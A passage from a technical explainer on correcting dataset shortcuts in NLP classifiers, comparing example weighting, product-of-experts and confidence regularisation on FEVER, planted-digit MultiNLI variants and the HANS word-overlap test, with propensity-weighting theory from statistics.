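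BERT, trained on FEVER with claims and evidence, correctly classified 86.2% of the supported and refuted pairs in the development set, but only 58.3% of the generated pairs. NSMN's accuracy fell from 81.8% to 58.7%, even though Schuster and colleagues had picked only original pairs that NSMN classified correctly.

### Weights that balance phrases

A symmetric training set would have been too expensive to write, so Schuster and colleagues weighted the existing one. They didn't estimate a propensity and invert it. They gave claim i the weight 1 + α_i, with α_i positive, and solved directly for weights that break the link between phrases and labels. For each phrase j and label c, they define

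b_j^c = (weight of claims with phrase j and label c) / (weight of all claims with phrase j)

and choose the weights that minimise

Σ_j max_c b_j^c + λ‖α‖₂.

The first term adds up, over all phrases, the share of the label most strongly associated with each phrase. With three labels, this share is smallest when each label has a third. The second term, the square root of the sum of the squared α_i, penalizes large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The main model then trains on the loss Σ_i (1 + α_i)L_i.

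For a single phrase, the result is close to inverse propensity weighting. Suppose 1,000 claims contain "did not", of which 830 are refuted, 85 are supported and 85 lack enough evidence. To give the three labels equal total weight, each of the 170 claims that aren't refuted needs 9.8 times the weight of a refuted claim. The inverse propensities have the same ratio, at 1.2 for refuted claims and 11.8 for the others.

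The methods differ once claims contain several phrases, because each claim has only one weight for all its phrases. Solving for the weights also avoids dividing by an estimated probability, so it avoids the tiny denominators that occurred on Quora. But it still requires positivity. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) found that every SNLI hypothesis with "nobody is" has the label "contradiction", so the share b is 1 whatever the weights are.

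On FEVER, the optimisation weakened the link between individual phrases and the refuted label, as intended. The share of refuted claims among those with "did not" fell from 0.83 to 0.35, and for "failed to" it fell from 0.88 to 0.33. But the claim as a whole can still predict the label. If claims with both "did not" and "award" or neither were always refuted, and claims with just one were always supported, each phrase could look balanced while the two together determined the label. Schuster and colleagues do not report how well a claim-only model does on the weighted data.

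### What the development set lost

They trained BERT and ESIM, an older network without BERT's pretraining, with and without the weights (accuracy in %):

| Test | Model | Unweighted | Weighted | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development set | BERT | 86.2 | 84.6 | −1.6 |
| Development set | ESIM | 80.8 | 76.0 | −4.8 |
| Generated pairs | BERT | 58.3 | 61.6 | +3.3 |
| Generated pairs | ESIM | 55.9 | 59.3 | +3.4 |

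On these figures, weighting raises BERT's overall accuracy if at least a third of the claims it checks resemble the generated pairs. For ESIM, the share would have to be almost three fifths.

The gains are modest, and the test may overstate them. In the three new pairs in each group of four, the original claim appears only with its label reversed, while the new claim appears with both labels. A model that ignored the evidence and gave every original claim the opposite of its FEVER label would therefore get two of the three right, or 67%. Both weighted models scored lower than that, so some of their improvement could be overcorrection.

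Schuster and colleagues attribute the loss on the development set to the shortcut. "Did not" is also associated with refuted claims in that set, so a model that relies on the phrase less will miss some answers it used to get right from the phrase alone. If this explains the whole loss, the loss should not be a concern.

*Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) offers some evidence for this reading. It examined a language-inference model trained with a product of experts, which multiplies the main model's predictions by those of a bias-only model during training. The model lost accuracy mostly on examples that the bias-only model could solve. Putting the bias-only model back for testing restored both the accuracy and the original weakness.

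Dropping the shortcut does not fully explain the loss, because models with similar gains lost different amounts of accuracy. ESIM lost three times as much as BERT for almost the same improvement. A product of experts in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) gained 9.8 points on the symmetric test, three times as much as Schuster and colleagues' BERT, and lost only 1.5 points on the development set.

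Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) found in *Learning from Others' Mistakes* that much of the lost accuracy was avoidable. When they used a small language model as the bias-only model in a product of experts, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 82.0% on FEVER's development set and rose from 55.1% to 60.0% on the symmetric test. Adding back some of the ordinary training loss brought the two figures to 85.3% and 57.9%. This recovered about nine tenths of the lost development-set accuracy and gave up roughly two fifths of the gain on the symmetric test, though the second fraction is uncertain because symmetric scores vary by several points between runs.

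In another of their experiments, training clearly steered the main model away from correct answers in general, not just from the shortcut. The bias-only model was larger and had learned much of the actual task, and the main model's accuracy on MultiNLI dropped to 28%, below the roughly 33% expected from guessing. A bias-only model can do similar harm through weights if it gives high propensities to examples that it solved legitimately.

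The phrase-balancing weights may reduce accuracy less than it first appeared. When Utama and colleagues repeated the BERT experiment, averaging five runs, accuracy on the development set fell only from 85.8% to 85.5%. They still found the gain, from 57.9% to 61.7%. In *DBR*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) compare methods and report that example weighting scores 1.6 points above plain BERT on FEVER's development set, but 3.1 below it on MultiNLI and 5.8 below it on the Quora pairs. The weighted figures come from an earlier paper, so differences in training could explain part of these gaps.

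### Softening the target instead of the weight

If useful signal is lost because biased examples count for too little, one answer is to let them all count fully but teach the model to be less sure of them. Utama and colleagues call this confidence regularisation. It takes four steps:

1. Train an ordinary model, the teacher, and record the probabilities p̂ that it gives to each label of each training example.
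2. Train a bias-only model, which for FEVER sees only the claim, and record the probability β that it gives to the correct label. This is the estimated propensity.
3. Soften the teacher's probabilities according to β.
4. Train the main model, which has the same architecture as the teacher, to reproduce the softened probabilities.

The formula for the third step is

S(p̂, β)_j = p̂_j^(1−β) / Σ_k p̂_k^(1−β).

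At β = 0 the teacher's probabilities don't change, and at β = 1 every label gets the same probability. Suppose the teacher gives 0.90 to "refuted" and 0.05 to each of the other two labels. If the claim's wording barely helps predict the label and β is 0.3, the target for "refuted" is 0.79. If the claim contains "did not" and β is 0.8, the target is 0.47, with 0.26 for each of the others.

For any β below 1, "refuted" remains the most likely label, so the main model still learns the teacher's answer to biased examples. This helps explain why it keeps its accuracy on the development set. But training pushes it less toward becoming so confident in "did not" that no evidence could change its answer.

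These are the results on FEVER, where the second symmetric test is a later version of the first (accuracy in %, averaged over five runs):

| Method | Development set | Symmetric test 1 | Symmetric test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 85.8 | 57.9 | 64.4 |
| Phrase-balancing weights | 85.5 | 61.7 | 66.5 |
| Product of experts | 83.3 | 61.7 | 65.5 |
| Confidence regularisation | 86.4 | 60.5 | 66.2 |

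Confidence regularisation kept most of the gain and lost nothing on the development set. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole loss was accuracy that came from the shortcut, but it doesn't rule it out. Learning from a teacher's probabilities, even without softening them, can improve a model. On MultiNLI it raised accuracy from 84.3% to 84.6%, and a similar benefit could hide a small loss from giving up the shortcut.

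The trade-off also appears on MultiNLI, in a milder form. Utama and colleagues trained a bias-only model on the hypotheses and tested on a "hard" subset, whose labels such a model cannot guess. Confidence regularisation raised accuracy on that subset from 76.8% to 78.3% and scored 84.6% on the ordinary development set. The product of experts scored higher on the hard subset (79.8%) but lower on the ordinary set (83.5%). On a separate test of misleading word overlap, confidence regularisation gained eight points without lowering ordinary accuracy.

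Weighting doesn't always reduce accuracy. In one variant, Utama and colleagues dropped the soft targets and used the softened probability of the correct label as an ordinary weight. When the teacher is right, this weight lies between 1/3 and 1, so no example counts for much more than another. Accuracy on MultiNLI was 84.7%, slightly above ordinary BERT, and the score on the word-overlap test improved about half as much as with the full method. Mild weights evidently preserve the training signal but correct the bias less.

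Confidence regularisation lowered accuracy on the Quora pairs from 88.4% to 85.0% for duplicates and from 92.5% to 91.5% for the rest. The bias-only model, which used the words the two questions share, classified almost 80% of the training pairs correctly. It gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 on 53% of the pairs, compared with 12% in MultiNLI. Confidence regularisation moves the targets for such examples close to uniform, which left the main model little to learn from. The method keeps every example, but that isn't enough to preserve accuracy when most of them are strongly biased.

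### When a phrase should count

All these methods assume that somebody has correctly decided what counts as a shortcut. *Competency Problems* (2021) takes the strictest view, that in complex language tasks every correlation between a single feature and a label is spurious. On this view, the word "amazing" alone shouldn't indicate whether a review is positive, because the context may be sarcastic or contain a negation. Schuster and colleagues' approach of flattening every phrase's correlation with the label fits this view well. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) contrasts this view with the causal tradition, which generally calls a correlation spurious only if it has no direct causal explanation. By that standard, "amazing" is legitimate evidence because a reviewer's opinion leads them to write it.

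It is harder to say whether negation is a spurious feature. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) compares it with the name of a film's director, which may correlate with good reviews. Replacing the director's name doesn't change a review's sentiment, but the label of a claim depends on whether the claim is negated, even though negation alone doesn't determine it. For example, deleting "did not" from the claim about Magic Johnson flips the correct label.

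A fact-checking model has to take "did not" into account but shouldn't base its verdict on that phrase alone. Weighting suits this case because it leaves the text intact and changes only how often the phrase appears with each label. Hiding the phrase is riskier. Li, Tang and colleagues trained BERT to give similar predictions with and without the words that most influenced it. When they always hid those words, accuracy on the first symmetric test stayed at 55.1%, the same as for ordinary BERT. It rose to 59.2% when they hid the words mainly in examples that were easy for a bias-only model.

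A strong correlation between a phrase and a label doesn't show that a model uses the phrase. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model edit a suspected feature out of a text while preserving the correct label, then measured how far the classifier's prediction moved. People still have to judge whether the classifier should depend on the feature. BERT relied on nine of the ten suspicious features they found in MultiNLI. The exception was the combination of "always" or "every" in one sentence with "never" or "no" in the other, which multiplied the odds of its label by ten. In film reviews, none of the 13 word features they could test had a significant effect, although these features predicted the sentiment well. Correcting for such features on one review dataset barely changed accuracy, which went from 92.1% to between 91.9% and 92.0%.

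For FEVER's negations that judgement is fairly easy, because they come from how annotators wrote the claims. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) describes this kind of bias as more problematic than the biases in collections of naturally occurring claims. Whether a model should rely on its knowledge of the facts depends on the claim. Schuster and colleagues give the example of a claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had never won Wimbledon, which was true until July 2019. A system that checks claims against current evidence should not answer from memory, but memory is good evidence for claims about settled history.

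### Larger language models

The distinction between shortcut and knowledge matters more for large language models. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, reached 79.1% on FEVER's supported and refuted claims after training on the claims alone. In *ContextClaim* (2026), GPT-4o reached 88.7% from the claim alone, and adding a summary of relevant Wikipedia text raised this only to 89.3%. GPT-4o had no special training for the task, so its accuracy probably came mostly from factual knowledge, perhaps including some memory of the dataset. Its claim-only probabilities would therefore make poor propensities. Inverting them would give the most weight to claims about obscure facts and claims with wrong labels, as well as to claims with misleading phrases.

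A model that is accurate without evidence may still use evidence when it has some. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 claims from AVeriTeC, a newer dataset of real claims. It got 81.0% right from the claims alone and 87.3% with evidence chosen by annotators, a difference of four claims. With passages from a simple search, it got 38.1% right. The passages evidently influenced its answers, even where it would have done better relying on its own knowledge.

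Accuracy can still trade off against use of the evidence. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) tested classifiers that predict FEVER labels from a language model's internal representation of the text. Classifiers that could use the claim reached about 84% accuracy but tended to keep the same answer when the evidence changed. Those restricted to the evidence were less accurate but responded more to the change.

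*Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (Sun, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct measurement of the accuracy lost in larger models. Like phrase balancing, its method aims to make every label equally common for each value of a bias feature, but it has a language model rewrite examples instead of weighting them. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, trained on the rewritten data, each lost half a point on MultiNLI, hardly more than the variation between runs. They lost 0.6 and 0.5 points on Quora pairs, where the loss was clearer because the results varied less. They gained 3.1 and 3.4 points on PAWS, a set of question pairs that share most of their words but usually differ in meaning, and 4.0 and 2.2 points on SNLI, which they had not been trained on.

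These models are about 70 times the size of BERT, yet they still lost a little accuracy with balanced data. They also had biases to correct. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) found that accuracy dropped quickly as test examples combined more misleading features, up to five at once, although larger models were generally more robust.

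## Planted label tokens in sentence pairs: the choice of weight formula

In a real dataset nobody knows the true propensities, so a disappointing result may come from bad estimates or from the formula that turns them into weights. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, made the propensities known by planting the bias themselves. They put one of three digits, which stand for the labels entailment, contradiction and neutral, in front of every hypothesis in MultiNLI. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, later did much the same. In their example, the hypothesis "Jobs never held onto an idea for long" contradicts the premise that Jobs never let an idea go, so the bias-aligned version starts with the digit for contradiction.

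Clark and colleagues made three versions of the dataset:

- *Indicator*: the digit matches the label 80% of the time.
- *Excluder*: the digit matches the label only 3% of the time, so it nearly rules out one of the three labels.
- *Dependent*: for 80% of the pairs, the digit matches the label with a probability of 90%, and the hypothesis ends with an extra "0". For the other 20%, the digit is random and the hypothesis ends with a "1". The ending therefore shows whether to trust the digit.

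The bias-only model saw only the first digit, even in the Dependent setting. The main model was a network similar to ESIM. In the out-of-distribution test set, the digits were random.

Clark and colleagues gave each training pair the weight 1 − p, where p is again the bias-only model's probability for the correct label. They compared this with a product of experts and with learned mixing, a variant in which the main model adjusts how much the bias-only model counts. For reference, they also trained a model on random digits. The table gives the accuracy on each test (in %):

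| Training method | Indicator, out / in | Excluder, out / in | Dependent, out / in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.36 / 86.49 | 68.06 / 83.56 | 63.23 / 87.90 |
| Weights of 1 − p | 75.44 / 82.74 | 70.36 / 83.29 | 69.81 / 85.50 |
| Product of experts | 76.27 / 81.32 | 77.33 / 80.41 | 71.85 / 84.98 |
| Learned mixing | 76.29 / 81.35 | 77.80 / 78.86 | 75.75 / 77.70 |
| Random digits | 78.94 / 78.94 | 78.94 / 78.94 | 78.86 / 78.86 |

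A model that ignored the digit would score about the same on both tests. On Indicator, weighting shrank the gap between the two scores from 17 points to 7, nearly as much as the product of experts did. On Excluder, weighting shrank the gap only from 15.5 points to 13 and recovered about a fifth of the accuracy lost to the bias, compared with 85% for the product of experts.

### What 1 − p leaves behind

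Clark and colleagues suggest that weighting failed on Excluder because the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of about 50% on almost every pair, so nearly all the weights are the same. They see this as a general weakness of weighting, which needs at least a few bias-free examples to learn from.

Excluder has counterexamples, since the digit matches the label in 3% of MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs, or nearly 11,800. Positivity holds, so weights that balance the labels exist. The weights were nearly uniform because of the formula used to compute them.

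In Clark and colleagues' Excluder set-up, each digit nearly rules out one label, which has a propensity of 0.03. The following calculation is not in their paper, and it assumes that the other two labels are equally common for each digit, which gives each a propensity of 0.485. With the formula 1 − p, the nearly excluded label has a weight of 0.97 and the others have weights of 0.515. The nearly excluded label then has a total weight of 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.029, against 0.485 × 0.515 = 0.250 for each of the others, so it gets 5.5% of the total weight. With 1/p, the weights are 33.3 and 2.06, and each label gets a third of the total.

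| Weight | Indicator: share of suggested label | Indicator: effective sample size | Excluder: share of excluded label | Excluder: effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1 − p | 47% | 60% | 5.5% | 98% |
| 1/p | 33% | 42% | 33% | 24% |

The 1 − p weights hardly changed the Excluder data, as the effective sample size of 98% shows, and this fits the small gain in accuracy. Full balance would have reduced the effective sample size to 24%, which is still about 94,000 pairs. Clark and colleagues did not test 1/p, so we don't know how well it would have done, and weights that differ by a factor of 16 might have hurt training. Their result is evidence against the 1 − p formula, but it provides little evidence about weighting in general.

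Raising 1 − p to a power strengthens the correction, but the right power depends on the bias. Indicator would need a power of about 1.4 and Excluder about 4.4. Someone who knew the propensities well enough to calculate the right power could use 1/p instead.

Utama and colleagues kept the 1 − p weight but weakened it during training to limit the loss of useful signal. They raised the bias-only probabilities to a power that started at 1 and gradually fell, then rescaled them to sum to 1. At a power of 0, every label would have a probability of one third, so every pair would have the same weight. On Indicator, a power of 0.8 would already raise the suggested label's share from 47% to 56%. Utama and colleagues acknowledge that the main model may pick up the bias again, and recommend ending at a power close to 1.

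Their own experiment with planted digits shows how quickly this could happen. They added digits to 30% of the MultiNLI pairs, with 60% to 90% of those digits correct, and trained BERT without correcting for the bias. Early in training, its accuracy reached 100% on test pairs with the correct digit and fell to almost 0% on pairs with a wrong one. Pretraining evidently did not protect BERT from the shortcut.

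### Why the formula works for two classes

With only two labels, a weight of 1 − p does balance them. If one label has propensity p for some value of the bias feature, the other has 1 − p, so both get a total weight of p × (1 − p). For the turtles and tortoises, where 90% of the photographs were bias-aligned, the weights are 0.1 for those photographs and 0.9 for the rest, the same one-to-nine ratio that 1/p gives. The formula stops balancing the labels when there is a third, because 1 − p is then the combined probability of two other labels.

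Statisticians know the two-class version as overlap weights. Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2014), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, derive them from a general family. Let e(x) be the propensity score of a person with characteristics x. Any weights of the form

h(x)/e(x) for treated people and h(x)/(1 − e(x)) for untreated people

give both groups the same distribution of x. The function h determines which population they represent. Setting h = 1 gives inverse propensity weights and represents everyone in the study. Setting h = e(1 − e) gives 1 − e for treated people and e for untreated people, so each person's weight is the probability of the treatment they did not receive.

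These weights favour people who could plausibly have received either treatment. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What is Overlap Weighting, How Has it Evolved, and When to Use*, describe such patients as "on the fence" and argue that doctors most need evidence about them. People who were almost certain to get one treatment count for little, since there is hardly anyone to compare them with. Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky prove that if samples are large and outcomes are equally variable in both groups, overlap weights give the smallest variance of any weights in the family. Overlap weights also avoid the arbitrary cut-offs used to discard extreme propensities. In one example the paper cites, discarding propensities below 0.1 or above 0.9 removed 90% of the sample.

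The Quora pairs have two labels, so overlap weights (1 − p instead of 1/p, where p is the estimated propensity) would have suited them. A pair with a propensity of 0.0001 would get a weight of 0.9999 instead of 10,000, and an error of 0.001 in the propensity would change the weight by only 0.001. The labels could still end up unbalanced. If the rarer label has a true propensity of 0.002 at some counts but an estimate of 0.001, it gets two thirds of the weight there under either formula. But with 1 − p, pairs with those counts have an average weight of only 0.003, compared with 0.5 where the labels are evenly mixed, so the error has little effect.

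However, overlap weights change the population that the data represent. Lu and colleagues note that the two kinds of weights can give quite different estimates when overlap is poor and the treatment works better for some patients than others. A text classifier trained with overlap weights would learn little from examples whose bias feature nearly determines the label. This matters if those examples contain subjects or constructions that are rare elsewhere.

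Li and Li (2018), in *Propensity Score Weighting for Causal Inference with Multiple Treatments*, extend overlap weights to three or more groups. The weight for a member of group j is

(1/e_j) / (1/e_1 + 1/e_2 + … + 1/e_J),

where e_j is the probability of belonging to group j and J is the number of groups. With two groups this reduces to 1 − e_j, but with three it doesn't. The numerator balances the groups, and the denominator reduces the weight of people who are very unlikely to belong to one of them.

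They applied it to medical spending by 20,446 American adults, with weights that balanced health status across four racial groups. Inverse propensity weights cut the effective size of the Asian group from 1,446 people to 10, and one person held almost a third of that group's weight. With generalised overlap weights, the effective size was 1,166. The estimated difference in yearly spending between white and Asian adults was $2,402 with inverse propensity weights and $1,160 with generalised overlap weights.

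Such a large improvement is possible only if some people have more balanced propensities than others. In Excluder, every pair has the propensities 0.03, 0.485 and 0.485 in some order, so the denominator is the same for all pairs and the generalised overlap weights are proportional to 1/p. They would restore full balance, but the effective sample size would be 24%, the same as with inverse propensity weights.

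### Weights that ignore the true label

A weight can fail more completely if it depends on the bias-only model's confidence but not on the correct label. In Indicator, the bias-only model always gives 80% to the label that the digit suggests. A formula based on this top probability gives every pair the same weight, even when the digit is wrong, so training with it is the same as ordinary training. In data where the strength of the bias varies, such a formula can downweight the most biased phrases, but it downweights the counterexamples too and leaves the labels within each phrase as unbalanced as before.

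*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) seems to be an example of weighting by top confidence. Despite its title, it describes a method that weights each example by one over the top probability raised to the power 1.5. On SNLI, the paper reports that weighting lowered accuracy from 89.3% to 89.1% and agreement with a hypothesis-only model from 49.85% to 45.0%. These figures need caution because the caption on the comparison of different powers calls it "simulated", and the paper gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in others. Its example weights also differ by a factor of ten where the stated formula gives less than four, so the code may have used a different formula. The reported drop in agreement is therefore weak evidence that weighting by top confidence works.

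Removing every example that the bias-only model gets right is an overcorrection. In Indicator, this would leave only pairs whose digit is wrong, and the main model could learn to avoid the label the digit suggests. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, tried removal on SNLI with a bias-only model that ignored word order and was right 81% of the time. On the ordinary test, BERT's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 35.8%. ESIM's fell from 88.0% to 22.2%, which is well below chance. A product of experts with the same bias-only model left BERT at 84.7% and ESIM at 62.3%.

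### Multiplying predictions instead

During training, as on FEVER, the product of experts multiplies the main model's probability for each label by the fixed bias-only model's probability for that label, then rescales the products to sum to 1.

Clark and colleagues justify the multiplication with Bayes' rule. Let b be the bias feature and r everything else in the example. Then

p(y|b, r) ∝ p(y|r) × p(b|y, r) = p(y|r) × p(b|y) ∝ p(y|r) × p(y|b)/p(y),

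where ∝ means "proportional to" as the label varies. The equality in the middle assumes that b and r are independent once the label is known. In Indicator, this means that among all contradictions, for example, the digit is unrelated to the rest of the text. The labels in MultiNLI are about equally common, so p(y) makes no difference. The bias-only model supplies p(y|b), which leaves p(y|r) for the main model to learn, and that is the prediction we want.

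Suppose the text of an Excluder pair alone would give the three labels probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the digit nearly rules out the first label. Multiplying these probabilities by 0.03, 0.485 and 0.485 and rescaling gives 0.08, 0.69 and 0.23. The product can be correct for the biased data while the main model still favours the first label.

The start of training shows why the main model doesn't learn the digit. The main model then gives every label a probability of one third, so the product's probabilities equal the bias-only model's. Each pair raises the score of its correct label by 1 and lowers every label's score by the probability the product gives that label. For a given digit, the excluded label's score rises by 1 in the 3% of pairs where it is correct and falls by 0.03 in every pair, so its average change is zero. The same is true of the other two labels, at 48.5% each. In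 ordinary training, every pair lowers the excluded label's score by a third, for an average change of −0.30. With 1 − p weights, scaled to average 1, the change is −0.28, so the main model still learns to avoid that label.

Weights of 1/p also make the average change zero. Given exact propensities and a sufficiently flexible main model, 1/p weighting and a product of experts have the same ideal solution, in which the main model's probabilities are proportional to p(y|x)/p(y|b), where x is the whole input. Weighting divides by p(y|b) directly, whereas the product of experts requires the main model's output times p(y|b) to match p(y|x).

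Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction*, reach a similar result from another starting point. They want the classifier with the highest accuracy averaged equally over all combinations of label and bias feature. During training, their method adds the logarithm of p(y, b) to the main model's score for each label. This is equivalent to multiplying by p(y|b), because p(b) is the same for every label of a given example and cancels. They prove that minimising this loss gives the classifier they want, provided each input has only one value of the bias feature. They also remark that researchers have said surprisingly little about how to set optimal weights.

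The two methods can still behave differently in training. Under a product of experts, the gradient from any one pair with respect to a score is at most 1 in magnitude, while a weight of 33 makes a single pair's gradient 33 times larger. This may be a good reason to prefer the product of experts on data like Excluder.

However, both methods need counterexamples. He et al., who proposed the product of experts at about the same time, planted a label name at the start of each SNLI hypothesis. They gave the correct name to a set share of the training hypotheses and a random name to the rest, and they varied that share. At 90%, ordinary models lost about 20 points of accuracy on a test with random names. The product of experts never lost more than about 5 points at any share below 100%. At 100%, all the models could only guess. When the bias-only model is certain and right on every example, the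 main model has nothing left to learn. Weighting has the same problem when positivity fails, because there are no counterexamples to upweight.

### A bias that is only sometimes reliable

The product of experts did much worse on Dependent, scoring 71.85% on the out-of-distribution test. On pairs ending in "1", where the first digit is random, an unbiased model would give the suggested label an average probability of 33%. Clark and colleagues found that the main model gave it 22.5%, which means it had overcorrected.

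The cause is the independence assumption. The bias-only model's input includes the first digit but not the ending, so it assigns the same probability to the label the digit suggests in every pair. The digit is right about 79% of the time overall, but only a third of the time for the fifth of pairs that end in "1", compared with 90% for the rest. The bias-only model is far too confident on the pairs ending in "1". The main model's input includes the ending, so it learns to lower its own probability for the suggested label on these pairs until the product of the two models' probabilities is correct. The bias-only model is removed at test time, and this adjustment then makes the main model's predictions wrong.

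Weights of 1/p would lead to the same problem, since they have the same ideal solution. If wrong digits are evenly split, weighting by the bias-only model's probabilities would give each label a third of the weight for every first digit. But the suggested label would have 55% of the weight among pairs ending in "0" and 6% among those ending in "1". These two errors cancel in the total, so a check of the first digit alone would show perfect balance.

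Learned mixing deals with this by raising the bias-only model's probabilities to a power g before multiplying. The main model computes g for each example from its internal representation of the text, and a formula keeps g non-negative. At g = 1, this is an ordinary product of experts, and at g = 0 the bias-only model has no effect. On Dependent, g averaged 0.00 where the first digit was random and 1.91 elsewhere. A value above 1 is reasonable where the digit is right 90% of the time, because the bias-only model's 79% is too low there. Among pairs with a random digit, the average probability of the suggested label rose to 34.5%, close to the correct 33%. Out-of-distribution accuracy rose to 75.75%.

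This flexibility also allows the main model to set g to zero everywhere and learn the bias itself. Clark and colleagues discourage this with a penalty that grows as the bias-only model's contribution becomes more uniform. The penalty was hardly necessary for the planted digits, but in some of their question-answering experiments g stayed near zero without it. They chose the strength of the penalty on the test data because they had no other data with a suitable change in the bias, so scores with the penalty may be too high.

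The same group later tried to make the independence assumption true instead of working around it. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, trained a small and a large network together, then discarded the small one. Each had a final layer fitted to predict the label as well as possible on its own. If both networks picked up the same clue, multiplying their predictions would count it twice and increase the loss, so training removed the clue from one of them. When they trained the small network first and used it as a fixed bias-only model, the 2019 methods always did badly, sometimes close to chance. The small network had probably learned much of the real task, like the larger bias-only model that Sanh and colleagues tried.

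Planted digits make a formula's effect easy to see, but they don't show which method is best on natural biases. When Clark and colleagues trained BERT on the original MultiNLI and tested it on examples with misleading word overlap, the 1 − p weights did better than both the product of experts and learned mixing.

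## Word overlap in language inference: better answers, with the bias still encoded

The 1 − p weights did little against the planted Excluder bias, but they did better against a bias that occurs naturally in MultiNLI. When every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, the premise usually entails the hypothesis. A model can therefore score well by looking for shared words, but it will then conclude from "the doctor was paid by the actor" that the doctor paid the actor.

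McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, distinguish three forms of this shortcut and count the MultiNLI training pairs that support or contradict each one:

| Shortcut | Assumption: a premise entails | Example of a wrong conclusion | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any hypothesis made of its words | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 2,158 | 261 |
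| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | any complete phrase in its grammatical structure | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 1,004 | 58 |

Each row includes the pairs in the rows below it. With full overlap, 89% of the pairs are entailments, compared with about a third of MultiNLI as a whole. Partial overlap also predicts entailment. In a balanced sample of 5,000 pairs, Ravuru and Srivastava found that when the shared words made up more than half the length of the shorter sentence, about 54% of the pairs were entailments.

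Positivity holds, so weights could restore the balance, but many of the 261 counterexamples are of limited use. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can classify these pairs correctly with a second shortcut, that such a negation means contradiction, and still rely on word overlap for all other pairs. Weights computed from overlap alone would increase the weight of all 261 pairs by the same factor, so about half of the extra weight would go to pairs from which the model learns little about word order.

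### How HANS exposes the shortcut

McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS, in which every word in the hypothesis also appears in the premise. For each shortcut, they wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. Half of the 30,000 pairs are entailments, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%.

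To keep the test fair, HANS uses nouns and verbs that make sense together in any order, so a model can't reject a hypothesis just because it describes something absurd. Where a template depends on how a verb can be used, HANS includes only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MultiNLI in each of the necessary constructions. HANS also has only two labels. "The actor was helped by the judge" doesn't strictly rule out that the actor helped the judge, so it is unclear whether that pair is neutral or a contradiction, and the scoring counts either answer as "non-entailment".

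BERT and three older models, all trained on MultiNLI, nearly always answered "entailment". They were right on almost all of the entailed pairs, but their accuracy on the others was mostly below 10%. Among the lexical overlap pairs that are not entailments, BERT got 39% right when the hypothesis turned two joint subjects into subject and object, but none when the subject and object swapped places. McCoy and colleagues mainly blame the training data, because BERT had done well on other tests that require telling a subject from an object. If they are right, weighting could help, because BERT can already tell the two apart but the shortcut lets it answer without doing so.

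HANS is still a common test for this shortcut. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) used it to test the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, again trained on MultiNLI.

### Weights from five overlap features

To compute weights, Clark and colleagues trained a linear classifier on five features of each pair. Three record whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise, whether all of its words occur there, and what percentage of them do. The other two are the average and the largest distance between a word and its nearest match in the other sentence, measured using word vectors, which place words with similar meanings close together.

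Clark and colleagues required this bias-only model to give neutral and contradiction the same probability, and trained it with entailments counting as much as all other pairs combined. These choices affect the weights that the 1 − p formula produces, as a calculation not in their paper shows. If the model fitted the rebalanced data exactly, it would give full-overlap pairs a 94% probability of entailment and 3% for each of the other labels. The weights would then be 0.06 for entailments and 0.97 for the rest. This would reduce entailments' share of the weight among full-overlap pairs from 89% to 33%, close to their share of the whole dataset.

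The correction is much weaker when overlap is low. Among pairs with so little overlap that only 10% are entailments, the same formula raises the entailments' share of the weight to just 13%. Low overlap would still predict non-entailment, and testing on HANS could not reveal this because all of its pairs have full overlap.

With these weights, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 62.40% to 69.19%, and its accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 84.24% to 83.54%. A product of experts with the same bias-only model reached 67.92% on HANS and 82.97% on MultiNLI. Clark and colleagues also broke down the HANS results (accuracy in %):

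| HANS pairs | Correct answer | Unweighted | Weighted | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Entailment | 96.3 | 67.9 | 53.7 |
| Lexical overlap | Non-entailment | 49.0 | 77.4 | 81.3 |
| Subsequence | Entailment | 99.6 | 84.3 | 69.5 |
| Subsequence | Non-entailment | 7.9 | 44.9 | 62.9 |
| Constituent | Entailment | 99.3 | 81.0 | 70.9 |
| Constituent | Non-entailment | 22.3 | 59.6 | 69.2 |

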